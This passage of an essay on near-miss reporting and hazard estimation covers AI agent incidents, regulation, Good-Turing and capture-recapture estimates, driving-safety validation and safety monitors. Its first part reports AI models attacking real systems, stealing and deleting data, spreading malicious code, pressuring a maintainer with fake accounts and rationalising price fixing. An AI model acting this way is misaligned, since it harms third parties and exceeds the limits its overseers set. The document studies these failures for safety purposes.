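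None of this refutes the common cause hypothesis, which is about why near misses and accidents happen, not how often. The near misses also suggested a fix. Xu and colleagues added a checker that compares every proposed action with the user's original request, so a badly written instruction can't change what is allowed. In the mixed teams, the rate of lost restrictions fell from 47.1% to 0.9% and the rate of reserved actions from 12.5% to 2.0%. The task completion rate fell by 4.5 percentage points.

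### One developer's search through its records

A developer looking for dangerous behaviour in its own records lacks the known set of tasks and rules that a benchmark gives researchers. A set of incidents at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, illustrates this.

In an assessment published in September 2026, Anthropic describes four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened during security exercises built by the same outside partner. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left it connected. These were incidents rather than near misses because the models attacked real targets, and in one case a model took a company's user data and deleted records.

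Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts from exercises in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. It found three incidents and disclosed them on 30 July. But it had relied on an AI agent for the search, and the agent had missed a set of transcripts from other exercises with internet access. Anthropic discovered this in August, while gathering records for METR, an independent evaluator. The missed transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January.

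Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many. It filtered these for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that matched. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

That is reassuring about incidents of this kind. The first search failed because of which records it covered, and the second covered nearly everything. But the second search still depended on deciding in advance what to look for. Its first pass would have discarded any transcript without signs of internet access, even if the model had done something harmful.

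### Were there warnings?

Anthropic attributes the incidents to biased reasoning, meaning that the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and to recklessness in pursuing the task. Its earlier reports described milder cases of both. For example, one model described price fixing as unethical, then justified it and fixed prices in a simulated business. Anthropic therefore regards the incidents as a familiar kind of failure, but says they changed its view of how severe the consequences could be.

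So somebody had recorded the precursors, but Anthropic had not tracked biased reasoning closely or measured it during training until it analysed the incidents. By contrast, the airline whose crew narrowly missed the mountain in 1974 told its own pilots about the near miss.

Counting the mild cases might not have helped much. Anthropic later used an automatic classifier to look for mild cases in training. It also built a simulated exercise that resembled the most serious incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 had spread harmful software to real systems.

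| Model | Training episodes with mild biased reasoning, late in training | Simulated runs with a severely harmful action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.0% | 82% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 2.5% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 31% |

Mythos 5 had the fewest mild cases of the three models but was by far the most dangerous. The models were trained on different mixtures of tasks, so the comparison is rough, but it agrees with MasDrift. In both, the minor events revealed a real type of failure, but their frequency poorly predicted which model would do the most damage.

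### Rerunning a near miss

An investigator can restart a software agent from a point just before a near miss and see what it does the next time, which isn't possible with carts or pilots.

In one of the four incidents, an internal research model broke into outside accounts, realised that they were real and stopped. The stop was probably luck rather than good judgement, because when Anthropic restarted the model from points in the same record, it went on attacking the target in most of the new attempts. A hospital can't rerun a near miss in this way to find out how often a nurse would have noticed the wrong drug.

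Investigators can also rerun an incident with one detail changed to see whether that detail matters. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Making the situation look more real had little effect on Mythos 5, which stopped only when the evidence that it was real was unambiguous. Both models had done similar things, but the reruns suggest that they need different remedies. A clear statement of what is permitted might have been enough for Opus 4.7.

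The method also works when nobody was hurt. In July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported in October 2026 that no harm resulted. When it replayed the scenario, telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person didn't reduce the rate of attacks. A company that judged the event by its outcome would have had little reason to replay it.

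A model may behave differently in a rerun of an event than it would in a real one. Anthropic acknowledges this weakness in its simulated exercises, where the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the situation was simulated.

### The test that nobody had written

Anthropic writes that its pre-release tests "did not anticipate" these incidents but now cover them. It had never tried a security exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no intended solution within the permitted limits. A team listing hazards might well have thought of each feature separately, but together they put a model under pressure to leave the exercise and gave it an excuse to do so.

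The company has since added three kinds of scenario to its tests. One is a faulty exercise whose only solution is out of bounds. Another contains ordinary programming tasks that a model can't finish without breaking out of its restricted environment. The third is based on a break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

A model's result in one scenario is a poor guide to its results in the others. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took a severely harmful action in 27% of runs of the faulty exercise, but it tried to break out in 70% of the programming runs. The figures for Mythos 5.1 were 33% and 0%. None of the released models Anthropic tested repeated the Hugging Face attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in its tasks did so in 38% of runs.

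Hospital teams extend their lists the same way, adding an entry after each surprise. This protects well against a repeat, but Anthropic says other gaps are likely to remain, and the differences between scenarios suggest that a new scenario could produce another surprising ranking.

### What developers have to report

Other developers can learn from such events only if they hear about them. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a security evaluation. About 700 agents joined the attack, according to METR's August 2026 investigation. Californian officials nevertheless said the breach fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting.

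California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires developers of the most powerful models to report four kinds of "critical safety incident". Two cover death or bodily injury after the theft of a model or a loss of control over it. A third covers harm from a catastrophic risk, defined as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A break-in at another company that injures nobody doesn't fit easily into any of these.

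In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the same breach, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. An event can thus be serious enough for the state to sue over even if the developer did not have to report it.

The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold. Its "serious incidents" include serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to one person's health, to property or to the environment. But the event must have led to one of these outcomes, directly or indirectly, so the definition excludes near misses.

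Both laws have the weakness of other hazard lists, because legislators had to decide in advance which events would matter. A regulator who receives only reports that match the list will find it hard to learn that the list is wrong.

### Proposals for near misses

In a 2025 framework for AI incident reporting, Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim treat the level of harm as one of seven design choices. The others include who reports to whom, whether reporting is compulsory and whether reporters can stay anonymous. Separating these choices would let a regulator require reports of actual harm while inviting confidential reports of near misses, much as aviation does.

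Lindsey Gailmard and colleagues at Stanford argued in the same year that governments need reports of adverse events because testing before release can't reveal every risk. Anthropic's untested exercise is a good example, but it also shows the limits of their argument, because the incidents happened during testing, before any customer could have reported them.

Member companies of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, voluntarily share information with one another about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. Companies can be franker with each other than with a regulator, and a warning can reach a rival's engineers quickly. But outsiders can't tell what the members left out, and a developer outside the group may never hear of a danger the members have shared.

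Any scheme that covers near misses also has to handle a large number of reports. If only one in 1,000 of the 9.2 million transcripts that Claude reviewed for Anthropic had been reportable, a regulator would have received 9,200 reports from one company's search, about as many as NASA's whole aviation reporting system receives in a month. Skipped lookups would be far more numerous.

For common events like these, a developer could report rates, as long as it also stated what its detector can and can't find. PolicyGuide reported rates of 0% or 65% for the same kind of telephone-company task, depending on the method. Individual reports make more sense for events that surprised the developer, such as a model attacking a real target and stopping by luck. These reports could include the results of reruns, which would be much more informative to a regulator than the fact that nobody was hurt.

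Developers would still need a reason to report near misses. Pilots report their own mistakes partly because the FAA will usually waive the penalty. Neither California's Act nor the EU's offers AI developers similar protection. A lawyer who has read California's complaint against OpenAI may well advise a company to say as little as possible about an event that did no harm.

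## Estimating what is still missing, and combining a list with a learned boundary

A record of near misses contains only dangers that have already appeared, no matter how many people report. Statisticians can estimate part of what is missing by looking at how often new hazards turn up, how much two hazard lists overlap, or how long a machine has run without a failure.

### The chance that the next event is new

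Suppose a warehouse has recorded 200 near misses of 30 kinds, and 12 of those kinds have occurred only once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next near miss will be of a new kind is 12/200, or 6%. According to The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing*, Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked on such estimates while breaking German naval ciphers.

The estimate works because 12 of the 200 reports describe a kind of near miss that appears in no other report, and each of those 12 would have been a surprise if it had come last. The next report should therefore be of a new kind about 6% of the time, assuming that near misses are independent and conditions stay the same. At ten near misses a month, the warehouse should expect a new kind about every seven weeks.

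The 6% is the missing mass, the combined probability of all the kinds nobody has seen. It could all belong to one kind or be spread across a thousand.

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied the estimate to fuzzing, in which a tool runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to look for faults. Böhme treats each distinct behaviour of the program, such as a path through its code, as an ecologist would treat a species. A bug that hasn't appeared yet is an unseen species, so the chance of hitting one can't be higher than the chance of seeing any new species. If 50 paths have each occurred once in 10 million inputs, the next input has at most about a 5 in a million chance of exposing a new detectable bug. Böhme ran a popular fuzzer on six programs for a total of 8.2 months and found that the estimates had reasonably low bias, which shrank as testing went on.

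That fuzzer builds new inputs from ones that have already revealed something, so its inputs aren't independent and the chance of finding a given error rises during the test. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz developed estimators that correct for this in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (2021). An engineer who looks for near misses mainly where she found the last ones has the same problem.

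New things also tend to appear together. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give an example in which four pieces of code have run only once after 99 runs of a program, so the Good-Turing estimate is 4%. The 100th run enters a rarely used part of the program, and the number of such pieces jumps to 1,021. The estimate becomes 10.21, which can't be a probability. Their estimator instead counts the runs that contain something seen only once, which gives 3/100, or 3%. On eight real programs, its median error was one-fifth that of Good-Turing. By the same logic, a near-miss report that mentions a new operator, a new floor cleaner and a broken light should count as one surprise rather than three.

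The estimate also depends on what counts as a kind. If the warehouse treats every combination of speed, load and location as a separate kind, all 200 near misses may be unique, which would make the estimate 100%. If it files them all under "loss of control", the estimate will be zero. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, show the effect with data from wearable motion sensors. They divided the data by activity (14 states), then added the sensor's tilt (44) and the intensity of movement (78). The share of the data in states with few examples rose as the divisions became finer.

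Pal and colleagues also report that about 95% of the probability lies in states with fewer than five examples, both for very finely divided motion data and for 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis. They calculated this from the recorded frequencies, which give unseen states a probability of zero, instead of using Good-Turing. The 95% therefore shows how thinly they spread their data across states and doesn't estimate how much was missing.

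### How many hazards did both teams miss?

Capture-recapture uses lists instead of events to estimate how many hazards are missing. Suppose one team lists 40 hazards, another lists 30, and 20 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's hazards. If it also found half of all hazards, the total is 60. Together the teams listed 50, so about 10 would still be unlisted. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by tagging one catch and seeing what share of the next catch has tags.

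The calculation assumes that the second team was no more likely to find a hazard the first team had found than one it had missed. But real teams tend to find the same obvious hazards. For example, a system might have 80 hazards, 40 easy to find and 40 hard. If two teams each have an 80% chance of finding any easy one and a 10% chance of finding any hard one, each team will list about 36, and about 26 will be on both lists. The formula gives a total of 36 × 36 / 26, or about 50. The teams have listed 46 between them, so they would think only about four were missing when the real number is 34.

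Teams with different specialities can make the estimate too high. If mechanics list 40 hazards, programmers list 30 and only five match, the formula gives a total of 240. Someone also has to decide whether "worn brakes" and "slow stopping" are the same hazard. If a stricter judge reduces the matches in the original example from 20 to 15, the estimated number of unlisted hazards rises from 10 to 25.

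The two English hospital teams each listed 50 failures, and 17 were on both lists. From these figures, the formula gives about 147 failures in total, 64 of them on neither list. The real total was probably higher, because both teams came from the same organisation and used the same method.

### When nothing has gone wrong

If the cart completes 3,000 runs without a fall, the engineers can be 95% confident that the chance of a fall is below about 0.1% per run. This is the rule of three, which puts the upper limit at 3/n after n independent trials with no failures. A cart with a 0.1% chance of falling on each run would complete 3,000 runs without a fall with probability 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, and a more dangerous cart would do so less often.

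The trials have to resemble future use. If every run was on a dry floor, the limit doesn't apply to a wet one. If the engineers changed the braking software after run 2,000, only the last 1,000 runs count and the limit rises to 0.3%.

ISO 21448, an international standard, covers driving systems that can be dangerous even when nothing is broken. It uses the same mathematics in an example about automatic emergency brakes, which must not engage without reason too often. As Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) explain in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, the required distance without such an event is

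−ln(α) / A

where A is the highest acceptable rate and α is the permitted chance of passing a system that doesn't meet it. With α at 5%, −ln(α) is 3.0. If the acceptable rate is once in a million kilometres, the car has to drive 3 million kilometres without braking for no reason.

A single event is enough to fail the test. The engineers then have to start a new test instead of driving further, because repeatedly extending a failed test would let too many bad systems pass. Even a car that brakes without reason half as often as allowed has only a 22% chance of passing.

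Engineers can shorten the test by counting only the events that cause harm. If one unnecessary stop in ten leads to a crash, the acceptable rate of stops is ten times higher and the test distance falls to 300,000 kilometres, but the engineers then need evidence that the one-in-ten figure is right. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways to reduce the testing, including extreme value estimates from near misses. They found shortcomings in all ten and concluded that none could fully replace driving on real roads.

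### Unknown driving scenarios

ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous (*Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?*, 2023). Developers must explicitly evaluate the known scenarios and show by statistical testing that the risk from unknown ones is low enough (*Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, 2024).

In *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) estimate how much data developers need before they can call a set of scenario types complete. They trained a neural network to sort three-second scenes from German motorways into types, then added an imaginary type with a frequency of 0.1%. A computer drew scenes at random until every type had appeared, and repeated this many times. The table shows how many scenes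 were enough in 95% of the repetitions. The first row comes from an earlier study with artificial data.

| Known types | Scenes needed |
| --- | --- |
| 15 | 2,991 |
| 64 | 3,853 |
| 128 | 29,986 |
| 253 | 35,773 |

The first figure is almost exactly what the rule of three gives for an event with a frequency of 0.1%. The jump at 128 types probably occurs because some of those types appeared only once in the roughly 10,000 training scenes, so they were about ten times rarer than the hypothetical 0.1% event.

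The researchers had 14,058 scenes, more than enough for 64 types but less than half of what 128 types need, and they had no reliable way to decide which number of types was right. They call their figures approximate because they ran far fewer repetitions than their formula required. They had also balanced the data so that staying in lane, changing to the left and changing to the right were about equally common, so the frequencies don't match those on a real motorway.

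Developers can also use the dates on which new scenarios appear to estimate how often more will appear. JHP's *Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht* (2025), a German consultancy's report on a research project, fits the Crow-AMSAA model to these dates. In this model, the number of kinds of scenario found after t hours is λt^β, and a β below 1 means that new kinds appear more and more slowly. If β is 0.5 and a fleet found 100 kinds in its first 1,000 hours, it is now finding a new one every 20 hours. Quadrupling the driving to 4,000 hours only halves that rate, to one every 40 hours.

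Defining all the classes in advance makes the gaps visible, but there may be too many gaps to examine. In *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023), 1,104 hours of simulated driving covered 26% of the classes in a full scheme and left 3,702 unseen. Coverage was above 90% for a simpler scheme that included only pedestrians.

### When fixing what has happened barely helps

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that the number of kinds of unsafe surprise can matter more than their total rate. In *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018), he imagines a car that has one unsafe surprise per million miles. The car is tested for a billion miles, and engineers then fix everything that went wrong.

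| | 100 kinds of surprise | 100,000 kinds of surprise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each kind occurs once every | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Surprises during the test | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share of kinds seen | nearly all | about 1% |
| Good-Turing chance that the next surprise is new | almost 0% | about 99% |
| Miles per surprise after the fixes | almost none remain | 1.01 million |

The two cars perform equally well in the test, but the fixes make one nearly perfect and leave the other hardly any safer. Koopman doesn't use Good-Turing in this example, but it would distinguish the cars because almost every surprise in the right-hand column happens only once.

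*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that finding enough unknown hazards under ISO 21448 could be too expensive if their distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that much of the probability lies in rare kinds. Similarly, AI developers can search for inputs that make a model behave catastrophically and train it until those inputs are harmless, but users may still find others, as the Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* points out.

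The weak point of Koopman's example is its assumption that each fix removes only one kind of surprise. A car that learns to stop for any large object in its lane no longer needs separate fixes for sofas, ladders and cows. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) accepts that generalising from observed cases will help. But a fix can achieve less than engineers expect. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman cites a March 2026 news story about a school district that tried and failed to help train Waymo's driverless cars to stop for school buses.

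Engineers can also measure the total crash rate despite a heavy tail. JHP compared Waymo's cars in San Francisco with human ride-hail drivers in the same area and concluded that the comparison doesn't need an extreme amount of driving, because human drivers crash fairly often in cities. A company can therefore establish that its cars crash less often than human drivers without knowing what will cause the next crash.

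### What the estimates leave out

All three estimators assume that the future will resemble the record. If a city allows electric scooters on its roads or the warehouse installs a smoother floor, hazards appear that could not have been in the old data, and the estimates don't change until somebody records one.

These estimates also can't account for events that are never recorded. If nobody reports near misses on the night shift, a Good-Turing estimate of 6% applies only to the kinds of event that people report during the day. Capture-recapture misses hazards that neither team could have recognised, and a run with no recorded failure may have contained a failure that no sensor could detect.

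The estimates count events without weighting them by harm. Suppose one near miss in 1,000 belongs to a kind that causes 10,000 times as much harm on average as the others. That kind accounts for about 91% of the expected harm, but it has an 82% chance of being absent from a record of 200 near misses. Koopman makes the same point with Powerball. A million tickets would probably include no grand prize winner, although the grand prize is the result people care about most. Pal and colleagues propose weighting each state by its potential harm, but somebody would have to supply weights for states that nobody has seen.

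### Three ways to combine a list with learning

Since neither a list nor a learned boundary is complete, engineers can have the machine avoid everything either one forbids. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 situations are unsafe.

| What the machine avoids | Unsafe situations missed | Safe situations forbidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Listed hazards only | 30 | 20 |
| Learned hazards only | 20 | 90 |
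| Both, if their errors are unrelated | 6 | 108 |
| Both, if the list also lacks everything the learned boundary misses | 20 | 108 |

The last row shows the danger of shared blind spots, which are likely when the same engineers write the list and choose the sensors. Either way, the machine loses more safe options than it would with one source alone. For example, Seo and colleagues' block-pulling robot failed less often but ran out of time more often when its filter avoided unfamiliar states as well as known failures.

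In that arrangement, retraining can still shrink the learned part, for example after a few lucky runs on a wet floor. Engineers can prevent this by letting the algorithm add entries to the list but never relax it, so only a person can remove one. This protects the entries for rare disasters. If an accident happens once in 10,000 runs, an algorithm trained only on 1,000 runs without one might drop the entry for it. But by the rule of three, those runs show only that the accident rate is below 0.3%, a limit 30 times the true rate.

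The drawback is that mistakes accumulate. If each monthly retraining wrongly forbids another 1% of the remaining safe situations, 21% of the original safe situations will be forbidden after two years. Outdated entries also stay until somebody changes them. A rule that keeps the cart 2 m from the edge will still apply after better brakes have made 1 m enough.

Koopman's 2018 talk describes a stricter design in which the safety limits are not learned. A learned "doer" drives, and a simple conventional "checker" takes over when the vehicle leaves a fixed safe region. Engineers make this region smaller than the true safe region to keep it simple, which reduces performance somewhat. Only the checker is responsible for safety, so a hazard left out of the region's definition remains unaccounted for.

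Engineers can also study what the machine has learned to avoid and turn it into named rules, such as "on a wet floor, start braking 2 m from the edge". A reviewer can question such a rule, and an engineer can extend it to spilled oil or adjust it for a cart with different brakes. Müller, Böcking and Färber (2022) work towards such rules in *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning by Identifying Comprehensible Constraints in Expert Demonstrations*.

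Naming learned regions takes time, and simple rules are often cruder than the boundary they replace. A cart that travels at 2 m/s and brakes at the right point takes 6 seconds to cross the last 10 m of wet floor and stop at the edge. Under the simpler rule "never exceed 1 m/s on a wet floor", it takes 10.5 seconds. Some learned regions may also have no obvious name. Engineers who discard these may lose real hazards, so it is safer to keep each one as a temporary ban until somebody has investigated it.

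Constraints from any source can also slow training. *planning for potential*, a summary of research on reinforcement learning under safety constraints, reports that constraints generally make the task harder to learn and lower the expected value of states where they require extra steps. Rewarding the agent for taking those steps can offset the loss.

### Learning around an imperfect monitor

Ro, Lüttgen and Wolter (2022) tested such a combination in *Reinforcement Learning With Imperfect Safety Constraints*. Their safety monitor applies constraints written in advance but classifies some unsafe states as safe, perhaps because the surroundings have changed or the machine is damaged. A safety estimator learns from the monitor while the controller learns its task. It estimates which other states are unsafe and blocks actions based on those estimates.

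The test used a simulated pendulum, a 2 kg bar 1 m long that the controller had to balance upright by pushing left or right with a force of 2 N. The bar's weight is nearly ten times that force, so a bar that is almost upright but falling fast may already be impossible to recover. A monitor that checked only the angle would miss this. Adding the estimator reduced safety violations by 37%, and despite the extra caution, the controller learned faster because it had fewer violations early in training.

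The remaining 63% of violations would be far too many for a cart near an edge, and a pendulum has only two quantities to track, its angle and its speed of rotation. The estimator also depends on the monitor for its evidence. It can learn which states lead to an alarm, but it can't learn about a type of harm that never triggers one.

Ro and colleagues leave two questions open. The first is how to ensure that the estimated unsafe set includes every truly unsafe state, since the estimator can't provide a guarantee otherwise. The second is how to use what the estimator has learned to improve the monitor's written constraints as well.
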